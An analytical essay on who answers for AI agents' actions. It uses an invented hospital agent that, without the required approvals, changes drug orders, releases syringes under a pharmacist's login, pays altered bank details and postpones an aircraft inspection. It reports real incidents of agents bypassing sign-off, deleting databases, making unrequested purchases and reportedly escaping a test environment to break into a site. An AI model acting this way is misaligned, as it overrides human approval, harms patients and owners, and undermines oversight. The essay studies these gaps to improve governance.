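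At 2:30 the agent pays a supplier $48,000 for bags of intravenous fluid, using new bank details from the latest invoice. No regime in the table requires anyone to sign for this payment. The Federal Reserve's model guidance is for banking organisations and the models they use, so it doesn't cover a customer's agent. The bank making the transfer will check that the login is valid, but it doesn't have to check whether a person at the hospital chose the payment. The group may have its own policy that two managers approve anything above $25,000, but it could drop that policy at any time. If its shares trade on a US exchange, its chief executive and finance chief must certify its financial controls, but they don't have to sign for individual payments.

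At 3:45 the agent compares the test results with the limits and releases 400 syringes from the pharmacy. If the pharmacy supplies the group's hospitals without prescriptions for individual patients, it would normally have to register with the FDA as an outsourcing facility and follow the manufacturing rules, so its quality unit must approve the batch. A pharmacy that compounds for named patients is exempt from those rules only if a licensed pharmacist or physician does the compounding, and state pharmacy boards enforce their own rules on checking the work. Either way, a person was supposed to approve the syringes. If the agent used a pharmacist's password to release them, the record also contains a false signature.

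At 5:20 the agent finds that the helicopter is due for a required inspection in three flight hours and that no mechanic is free until Thursday. It postpones the inspection by 20 flight hours. No general rule requires anyone to sign for an entry in a maintenance calendar. Aviation law applies when the helicopter flies, because the operator may not, with narrow exceptions, fly it beyond the limit in its inspection programme. A mechanic signs only after doing the inspection, and the pilot in command must determine that the helicopter is fit to fly. But the pilot probably learns how many hours remain from the system the agent changed, and so could in good faith accept responsibility for an unlawful flight.

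The payment is a gap in the strict sense, because no regime requires anyone to sign for it. The heparin order and the syringes are breaches, because the law required a person's approval and the hospital's software went ahead without it. The postponement is in between. The regime requires a signature for the inspection and makes a pilot responsible for the flight, but has no equivalent for the postponement itself.

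### Six kinds of gap

Deleting footnote 3, which excludes agents from the bank guidance, would not have put a signature on the hospital's payment, because the hospital isn't a bank. The exclusion does leave a real gap for a bank that runs its own agents. But most payments that agents make will probably come from ordinary businesses, and the table has no row for an ordinary business spending its own money. That omission is reasonable to a degree, because a company that pays the wrong supplier mostly harms itself. It is harder to justify when the money was meant for wages or for a hospital's last order of fluids.

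The heparin order shows what happens when software has no declared intended use. The maker of a general-purpose agent has good reason not to mention medicine. But the FDA can look beyond the label to how a company advertises and designs a product, so a maker that promoted its agent to hospitals for adjusting doses could not avoid the device rules by calling it an office assistant. If the hospital made the connection without the maker's help, the FDA might treat the hospital as having given the software a medical purpose. Rules written for companies that sell devices don't fit hospitals well, though, and I doubt many hospitals would realize that changing a setting in the agent had made them a manufacturer.

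Approvals also go out of date. Suppose the group's medical director and chief pharmacist had tested the agent in June and approved it in writing. In September the supplier replaced the language model. In October the IT department added the payment tool, and in November the administrator added the words "avoid delays" to the standing instructions. Any of these changes could explain why the agent moved the inspection, but the product's name stayed the same. The change controls for aircraft and medical devices apply only to products those regimes already cover. Nobody outside the hospital would know that the June approval no longer described the agent in use.

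*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to treat such changes as seriously as a new model. It reports that what people can see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends critically on how the agent is set up, not only on the underlying model. An approval that names the model but omits its tools and permissions therefore leaves out much of what determines whether people can handle a failure.

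Even a current approval may cover the system without covering its individual actions. Aviation regulators accept this for flight software, but that software is tested far more than an AI agent, and a pilot can usually take over. It is harder to accept for an agent whose next action might be a payment, a dose or a calendar change, because a good record on one is weak evidence of how it will handle the others.

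The hospital could require a night supervisor to approve each action, but the approval might become a formality. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants saw prompts asking them to permit actions that went beyond the task. People in the human-in-the-loop group approved 40% of them. People who had written their own permission rules approved 67% of the overreaching actions that still reached them as prompts. The second group saw a different selection of actions, so the comparison doesn't show that writing rules made people careless, but even 40% is a high approval rate for unwanted actions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that if approvals are a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than the company's policy states.

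Finally, authority can pass between people, companies and agents until nobody who held it has made the decision. The agent combined an instruction from the administrator, who had no power to release syringes, with the access of the pharmacist, who had that power but received no request. Outside companies make this worse. The hospital's agent might ask a supplier's agent for a delivery date, receive a demand for a deposit, and pass the demand to a third agent, which pays it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on a business platform as a joint product of the platform and its customer. The platform can't foresee every use and the customer can't inspect the model, so each could honestly sign for its own part without anyone signing for the combination.

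### Agents that acted without approval

The hospital is invented, but agents have already taken comparable actions. In 2025 Amazon assigned its coding agent, Kiro, to fix a bug. According to Wang and colleagues, Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the two-person sign-off that Amazon required for changes to live systems, and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours. Amazon has blamed misconfigured access controls rather than the AI. That may well be right, but the sign-off still failed, because the engineer's permissions let the agent make the change without it.

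In April 2026, an agent in Cursor, a program for writing code, deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds, according to Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, and Wang and colleagues. At that speed, a person watching the screen would have had little chance to understand the command, let alone stop it. In October, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) described a similar loss at a Swedish reality competition, where an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a whole season.

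A smaller case more closely resembles the hospital's payment. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent only to find cheap eggs nearby, but it bought a dozen on his card for about $31.

Wang and colleagues collected 695 incidents from two public databases and classed 242 of them as involving high autonomy, meaning the agent took the lead while people delegated, approved or observed. They warn that these figures count reported incidents and don't show how often agents fail. Press coverage favours dramatic failures, and a company that restores a deleted file has no reason to report it.

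The regimes in the table generally don't require a professional to sign before somebody deletes a database or buys eggs. Companies write their own rules for these actions, as Amazon did.

### How independently agents work

The best public figures on everyday use come from one developer, Anthropic. It studied how people approve and interrupt Claude Code's work, and also examined 998,481 tool calls (single uses of another program) made by its customers' agents. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

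These numbers suggest that most agents were not doing anything like the hospital's agent. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where people can often undo mistakes. But 0.8% of a million calls is still 8,000, and an agent can cause serious problems even at that rate. If the hospital's agent made 500 tool calls, its four consequential acts would also be 0.8% of them. Humans were involved less often in harder work, in 67% of calls for the most complex tasks against 87% for the simplest. Anthropic's own model classified the calls, and the company could not see whether a customer's staff checked the results later or whether some of the actions were only simulated. The data are also from late 2025 and early 2026, so they may no longer describe current agents.

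Some companies deliberately leave the consequential step to a person. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an Amazon team whose agent investigates alarms on the service behind Kiro. In one overnight case, the agent produced a diagnosis in under 14 minutes, and the engineer on call read it and chose what to do. The agent only read data in 96.9% of its tool calls. A hospital could use an agent the same way, to notice the slow clotting and give a doctor a recommendation.

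Anyone asked to approve an agent needs evidence about it, and developers publish little. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025:

| What the public could find | Agents, of 30 |
|---|---|
| No internal safety results | 25 |
| No information on testing by outsiders | 23 |
| No default practice of disclosing that the agent is an AI | 21 |
| A safety evaluation of the agent itself, beyond its language model | 4 |
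| No documented way to stop it, despite running autonomously | 4 |

Across all the agents, 135 of 240 entries on safety were empty. Agents sold to businesses had the highest share of empty entries, at 66%, and several of those platforms let an event such as an incoming email start the agent without anyone present. An empty entry doesn't prove that the developer did no testing, and a large customer may get documents that the public can't see. Still, a chief pharmacist who wanted to know how one of these agents behaves with access to a batch system would usually have had to test it.

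### The general law that still applies

Agents don't escape every regime, even in the case of the hospital's night, because the rules for practitioners' orders, batch release and aircraft inspections apply regardless of who or what acted. Where no sign-off regime applies, ordinary contract, negligence and product liability law still does.

American contract law covered automated transactions long before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, calls a program an "electronic agent" if it starts an action or responds to records without review by an individual. *Section 14*, as published by the Massachusetts Legislature, allows two such programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. *From Chatbot to Checkout*, by the US think tank Future of Privacy Forum, concludes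 that AI agents can probably bind the people who use them. If the hospital's agent ordered the fluids from a supplier's agent, the hospital probably has to pay for them.

This rule has limits. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a law firm's article, notes that UETA applies only between parties that have agreed to deal electronically. The Arizona Legislature's version, *Automated transaction contracts*, leaves a contract's terms to the substantive law that governs it, so a hospital could still try ordinary defences such as mistake. TinyFish's *The Load-Bearing Word* describes a memorandum submitted to UETA's drafters that would have treated a program's operations as its user's acts but kept defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". Section 14 contains no such list, though a defence for unpredictable operation would have been very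 useful to anyone using a language model.

UETA is nearly the opposite of a sign-off regime, because it makes the contract valid even if no one has reviewed it. This is convenient for commerce but does nothing to make a person look at the order. UETA also doesn't protect the hospital if the new bank details came from a thief. Under the state laws on bank transfers, a payment order that passes the security procedure agreed between bank and customer generally counts as the customer's, so the hospital would probably bear the loss unless it could recover the money from the recipient.

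Companies also answer for what their software tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on the airline's chatbot, which told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument, holding that the bot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded about C$800 including fees. As TinyFish points out, the case concerned bad advice and did not decide whether software can form a contract. The ruling doesn't bind American courts. Still, it seems unlikely that any court would be more receptive to a hospital that blames its agent for a heparin order.

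The patient's claim there would be for negligence and wouldn't depend on finding anyone who signed. A lawyer could argue that the hospital was careless to give an untested office assistant the power to change drug orders. The patient would have to prove both that carelessness and that the lower dose caused the injury, which could be difficult if the hospital's logs record what the agent did but not why.

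In the European Union, a person injured by an agent will soon find it easier to claim compensation. The new Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and its recitals state that this should cover software (European Union's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2024)). The patient must still show a defect, damage and a link between them. The blog Inside Privacy adds that the damage may include psychological harm, and the law firm Reed Smith notes that companies can't exclude this liability by contract. Defectiveness depends partly on how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, so declaring that an agent has no medical purpose protects its maker less than it does under device law.

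The start date matters for software that changes constantly. Under the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December. Older products stay under the previous rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the directive, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). A supplier that replaces an old agent's language model in January may therefore bring the agent under the new rules. Member states also have to write the directive into national law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in June that only about a third had published draft bills, and that the drafts already reflected different interpretations of the directive.

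The directive wouldn't cover the payment. It compensates individuals for injury, property damage and some data losses, but a hospital that sends $48,000 to the wrong account has suffered a purely financial loss.

### Paying afterwards and signing beforehand

A defender of the present arrangement could argue that liability is enough. If the hospital expects to pay for its agent's mistakes, it has a reason to restrict the agent's access, test it and put a doctor in charge of doses. It also knows its own wards better than a regulator does, and its insurer may insist on the same precautions. The argument is good in the case of the payment, where the hospital bears most of the loss and can judge whether a second approval is worth a manager's time.

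It is a worse argument for the patient. Damages come years after the injury, and only if the patient discovers that software changed the dose, can prove that the change caused the injury, and finds a defendant with money. A doctor asked to sign at 1:10 a.m. could have looked at the chart and noticed, for instance, that the blood sample came from the same line as the infusion, which can make clotting look much slower than it is. The signature would also have recorded who accepted the decision and what they knew. It would not have guaranteed compensation, because the person who signs may be unable to pay, and it would have helped little if the doctor approved every request without reading it.

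The two also differ when a dangerous act causes no harm. If the helicopter flies 15 hours past its inspection limit and lands safely each time, no patient has a claim for damages, although the FAA could penalise the operator if it found out. If the system had required a mechanic's approval for any postponement, the mechanic could have refused it that night.

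## Proposals to make someone sign for what AI agents do

Lawmakers, regulators and companies have proposed several ways to assign responsibility for an AI agent's actions. The proposals differ mainly in who would be responsible: the business that uses the agent, a named executive, the software itself, a hospital or an insurer. Few are binding. The EU's AI Act is the broadest that is law, but its main duties do not yet apply.

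### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies those duties to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways a system can qualify. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that EU law requires an outside body to assess, as it does for many medical devices. Or its intended purpose may be on a list of sensitive uses in areas such as employment, education, essential services, policing and migration.

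The act divides oversight between the system's maker and the organisation that uses it, called the deployer. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the maker must design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

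The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend it if normal use may be creating a serious risk, report serious incidents, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A deployer that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

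An overseer has to be able to stop the system but doesn't have to approve what it does or accept responsibility for it. The act requires approval of individual decisions only for software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

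Suppose the hospital group with the night-time agent were in France. An agent that changes heparin doses would probably be a high-risk medical device, so the hospital would need a trained overseer with the power to stop it. The overseer would not have to be awake at 1:10 a.m. unless the maker's instructions required constant supervision. The $48,000 payment to a supplier is not on the list of sensitive uses, so the act would not require an overseer for it.

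Companies also have more time before these duties begin. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, partly because technical standards were late. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date.

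The act does the most to cover systems whose makers declare no sensitive purpose. Under the draft guidelines, a system presented as suitable for almost anything counts as intended for high-risk uses unless its maker consistently excludes them. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the maker's advertising promotes them. A supplier whose sales video showed its office agent adjusting drug doses would therefore struggle to avoid the rules.

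If the supplier clearly excluded medical uses and the hospital used the software for one anyway, the hospital could take on the maker's duties. DLA Piper (2026) goes further, arguing that the user generally defines the intended purpose of tools such as ChatGPT. The Commission's draft guidelines put more of the burden on the maker, which seems fairer, since a hospital can't redesign a language model. But the guidelines are not binding, and the Commission had promised separate guidance on this division of responsibility.

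The draft also avoids a weakness in the OCC's suggestions for US banks, which would let a bank lower an agent's risk class by assigning someone to supervise it. The Irish law firm Arthur Cox notes that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk. Several agents that coordinate towards a high-risk purpose count as one system, so a company can't escape the act by dividing the work among them.

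Critics object that the act relies on people to catch errors they often miss. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, quotes a speaker in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* who complained that too many people treat oversight as a "panacea". Companies may also not take the assignment seriously. IAPP reports that teams asked to document their human oversight point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

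The act requires the human overseer to have authority and a way to stop the system, which is better than only requiring someone to approve. But the duty to help overseers stay aware of automation bias is weak protection, given that doctors with 20 hours of AI training still followed errors planted in ChatGPT's output. The act would be stronger if deployers had to test how many mistakes their overseers catch.

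### A named executive outside finance

In British banks, a named senior manager answers for each part of the business, including any agents it uses. Extending that duty to ordinary companies would be the most direct way to make someone answerable for the hospital's payment. A rule could require each company that lets an agent spend money or change safety records to name an executive who accepts the agent's permissions in writing and has the power to switch it off.

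The nearest existing arrangement outside finance applies to AI developers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes how signatories must allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk:

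| Responsibility | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk |
| Ownership | Managing the risks that arise from the company's work |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking on them |
| Assurance | Giving the board an independent view of whether the process works |

The people responsible must also receive enough staff, money, information and computing power. This is useful because an executive who answers for an agent but lacks the resources to test it is little more than a scapegoat. However, the code covers only the developer, so a hospital that connects the model to its payment system doesn't have to name anyone.

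Many companies would have to improve how they govern AI agents to meet such a duty. American Banker cites a 2026 Deloitte report in which nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature way of governing them.

Company directors already owe duties of care, but mainly to the company, and a board can approve an AI strategy without anyone having checked what a particular agent can do. Opponents of a wider duty could argue that these existing duties make another title mere paperwork, but a written acceptance would establish who was supposed to check. Small firms have a better objection, since a florist whose agent orders roses gains nothing from an accountability regime. A threshold based on how much the agent can spend, or on whether its mistakes could injure someone, would exempt most small firms.

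The executive would still be signing for the agent in general. If the agent made 500 tool calls in a night, the executive would probably have seen none of them.

### Licensing the software

A more radical proposal in medicine, the Healthy Technology Act (H.R. 238), would amend federal drug law so that an AI system could count as a practitioner eligible to prescribe. Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced it in January 2025. The system would need both authorisation from the state concerned and approval, clearance or another authorisation from the FDA. The Cicero Institute, a think tank in Texas, has offered states a template bill on the subject.

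H.R. 238 would largely settle the dispute over Utah's pilots by treating the software as both a device and a practitioner. The bill had not left committee when Bressman wrote about it in April 2026, and it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. He thinks the bill's existence suggests that the legality of AI prescribing is at best unsettled without such a law.

The bill would remove the rule against drug orders that no licensed person has approved. The software's own authorisation would be enough, but a program can't accept responsibility, explain itself to a board or pay damages, and the bill names nobody to do these things instead. No one would have to answer for an individual prescription, although the maker would still answer to the FDA for the product.

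Bressman wants a fuller kind of licensing, modelled on that of doctors, with standards for entry followed by continuing education and surveillance. He compares AI today with American medicine before 1910, when the Flexner Report exposed wide differences between medical schools and prompted common standards. States still license doctors, but they rely on national bodies to set consistent requirements. He wants a central authority to set such requirements for AI.

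He doesn't think software should qualify by passing the exams doctors take. A model can answer the questions well and still invent facts, agree too readily with a patient, or give different answers to the same case. The authority would need tests for those faults. For example, it might describe the same patient to the model 100 times, with small changes in wording, and count how often the recommended dose changed.

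Suspending a program's licence could work better than suspending a doctor's in one respect, because it would stop every copy at once, even though software has no livelihood to lose. But errors would also be more dangerous, because every copy could make them. If a program wrote 50,000 prescriptions a day and got one in 10,000 dangerously wrong, five patients a day would be at risk until somebody noticed. Suspending it would then leave tens of thousands of people looking for another prescriber.

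Licensing could work if each licence covered one version of the software, expired after any material change, and named a company and a responsible clinician who accepted the duties the software can't take on. Licensing the software would then be more like certifying an aircraft than licensing a doctor.

### Guidance from Singapore and American standards work

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI, with advice for the ordinary businesses that most regimes do not cover. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks before deploying it, make people meaningfully accountable for it, add technical controls, and prepare users to supervise it.

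A hospital that followed this advice would give its agent only the tools it needed and decide in advance which actions require a person's approval, such as large payments or permanent deletions. It would also check periodically whether the approvers were still paying attention. Few of the other proposals address approvals that have become a formality.

The framework's weakness is that it is voluntary. It may still have some legal effect, because a court deciding whether a company was careless can compare the company's conduct with published advice. For example, a company that gave an agent all its passwords would find it harder to argue that nobody knew this was risky.

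In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. The draft explicitly included AI agents, which the US bank agencies excluded from their model guidance five months later. It would require boards and senior management to oversee AI risk, and institutions to keep an inventory of AI uses and rank each by its impact, its complexity and the institution's reliance on it. Comments closed on 31 January 2026, and the draft proposed a twelve-month transition period after the final version is issued. This suggests that the novelty of agents was not a compelling reason to exclude them, though broad principles are much easier to write than a method for validating an agent.

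In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. The same month, its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on how companies could identify agents, control what they may do, and keep records that connect an agent's actions to a person. NIST's standards are normally voluntary, and these would not decide who must sign. But without some way to identify agents and trace their actions to a person, a signature on an agent's permissions might mean very little.

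### Records that connect an act to a person

The technical proposals try to prevent false signatures, like the one on the hospital's syringes, by first giving each agent its own identity. The record then shows both who acted and on whose behalf. A 2020 internet standard for exchanging access tokens, the digital passes programs use to access one another, already supports this.

A pass for the hospital's agent could work as follows:

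1. The chief pharmacist signs a pass that lets the agent read batch results until 6 a.m. but not release anything.
2. The agent shows the pass to the batch system, which checks the signature, the time limit and the permitted actions.
3. If the agent tries to release the syringes, the system refuses and records the attempt.
4. If the agent hands part of the job to another agent, it can pass on only permissions it already has.

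If an administrator may spend $25,000 and the last step gives three agents each a copy of that limit, together they could spend $75,000. To stay within the administrator's limit, the agents would have to draw on a single shared budget.

Payment companies are working on a similar idea. In September 2025 Google and more than 60 other organisations announced a protocol for agents' purchases. It relies on "mandates", digitally signed records of what a customer has authorised. Customers sign for the particular purchase if they are present, or sign an instruction in advance if they will be absent. Such an instruction might allow the agent to buy fluids from one supplier for up to $20,000. The hospital's $48,000 payment would have exceeded that limit. A mandate that also fixed the supplier's bank details would have stopped the agent from using the new account.

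These tools could do more than any other proposal to keep track of authority that gets lost between several companies and agents, provided the companies all accept one another's records. They could also show when an approval has gone out of date, if each pass named the model version and tools it covered and expired when either changed. Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, argues that banks should establish the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene.

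However, a digital signature proves only that someone used a key, and that person may not have understood the request. An administrator could sign a pass that permits everything, just as people now click "allow" without reading. Nor would a signature make the instruction to "clear the backlog and avoid delays" any clearer. The records are still worth having, because they at least let an investigator see who took the risk of signing an unlimited pass.

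### Hospitals, examiners and Congress

Some proposals rely on an institution to supervise the AI it uses. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, has proposed one for academic medical centres, the hospitals attached to medical schools. He wants Congress to create a separate framework for AI models that these centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He argues that the law should neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts RAPS interviewed supported the plan.

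This plan addresses the poor fit between device rules and hospitals. An academic centre also has statisticians, ethics committees and doctors who can test a model on local patients. But the centre would be judging software it wanted to use, much as a Boeing unit made findings about the 737 MAX. Congress could reduce that conflict by requiring the centre to publish its results or have outsiders review them. The plan would also do little for a community hospital that buys a general-purpose agent and has nobody to test it.

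For banks, Harker would have examiners use the tools they already have. He has supervisory experience from leading the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025 (see his American Banker author page, *Patrick T. Harker*). His approach needs no new law, so regulators could start at once. The OCC's November framework has since given its examiners detailed questions about agents.

One objection is that old tools may not suit agents. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) warns against "category errors", in which a supervisor treats AI as a model, software or an outside service because it resembles one. An agent that moves money can be all three. Examiners could reduce this risk by starting with what the agent is allowed to do, as the OCC suggests, before choosing a category. The limits on supervisory criticism are harder to overcome, since an examiner who finds that nobody approved an agent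 may have no standard to enforce.

The state attorneys general want Congress to act on a much larger scale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) describes a September letter from 26 attorneys general of both parties. The letter followed a July attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Within a week, OpenAI admitted that its agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break in. According to the attorneys general, Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged that their agents had also entered the open web and done dangerous and unlawful things.

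The letter calls for:

- federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts
- government-led responses to incidents, with public findings
- experienced leaders who can make critical safety decisions without pressure to maximise profit
- international cooperation on the pace of AI development
- no federal override of state laws, and power for state officials to enforce federal protections

The third demand comes closest to sign-off, because it would make somebody responsible for those decisions. But it concerns the companies that develop AI, so even if Congress adopted the whole list, no one at the hospital would have to approve a payment. The demand for public findings could still help people who have to sign for agents. Aviation improved partly because investigators published what went wrong.

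### Insurance as a private sign-off

An insurer that covers an agent agrees in advance to pay for some of its mistakes. It can first demand tests, restrict what the agent may do, and charge more if the test results are poor. This is close to signing off on a product, and it can apply to ordinary businesses that no regulator supervises. AIUC, an American start-up that began selling this kind of cover in 2025, combines a standard for agents with audits and insurance. Governments can also require insurance, as Utah does for its prescribing pilot programs.

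Many established insurers have instead been moving to exclude AI from their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. The broadest version removes cover for bodily injury and property damage as well as for harms such as defamation. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted an even wider exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. It would apply to claims arising from almost any use of AI.

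Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because many companies' agents could fail at the same time. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a one in 1,000 chance a year of losing $1 million because of an agent. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will very rarely see more than 20. But if all 10,000 companies use the same language model, one bad update could cause all of them to lose money at once. The insurer might pay nothing for centuries and then owe $10 billion in a week. Its average yearly loss would be $10 million in both cases, but only the independent risks would be easy to insure. Limits on each policy and on total losses from one model would help, though they would leave customers with less protection.

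An exclusion can be useful if it makes a company reconsider an agent that no insurer will cover, but it can also leave an injured person with a claim against a company that can't pay. Insurers care about losses they may have to pay for, so they have little reason to prevent a wrong that nobody discovers or that costs too little to sue over. An underwriter would ignore a case like Cigna's $350 blood test.

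### What would still go unsigned

The table compares the proposals with the six kinds of gap that the hospital's agent revealed. It assumes that lawmakers adopt each proposal or, if the proposal is voluntary, that companies follow it.

Two of the gaps would stay largely open. Apart from the AI Act's rule on biometric identification, nothing here would legally require a person to approve any payment, dose or calendar change by an agent. That is partly sensible, since having to approve everything would remove most of the benefit of using an agent. A narrower duty could cover only actions that are hard to reverse and could seriously harm someone outside the company.

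The other problem is that approval can become a formality. Singapore's framework suggests checking whether reviewers remain effective, but it isn't binding. Airports test security staff by inserting false images of weapons into the X-ray pictures they see and counting how many they catch. A hospital could likewise plant 20 bad requests among a supervisor's real ones each month, with the software set to block them whatever the supervisor decided. If the supervisor approved eight of them, the hospital would know that the signature was a much weaker check than it appeared.

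| Proposal | No regime covers the activity | No declared purpose | Approval out of date | Nobody approves the single act | Approval is a formality | Authority split among several parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act duties (from December 2027) | Listed uses and products only | Mostly closed | High-risk systems only | Biometric identification only | Partly | Partly |
| Named executive in every company | Closed | Closed | Partly | Open | Open | Within one company |
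| Licence for software (H.R. 238) | Open | Prescribing only | Partly | Open | Open | Open |
| Singapore's framework (voluntary) | Closed | Closed | Partly | At chosen checkpoints | Partly | Partly |
| Agent identities and signed permissions (voluntary) | Partly | Partly | Closed if passes expire on changes | Only where a person signs for that act | Open | Closed if all parties take part |
| Gottlieb's plan for academic centres | Open | Those centres only | Depends on the law's terms | Open | Open | Open |
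| Existing tools for bank examiners | Banks only | Banks only | Partly | Open | Open | Open |
| Attorneys general's appeal to Congress | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Insurance | Partly | Partly | If the policy requires notice of changes | Open | Open | Partly |
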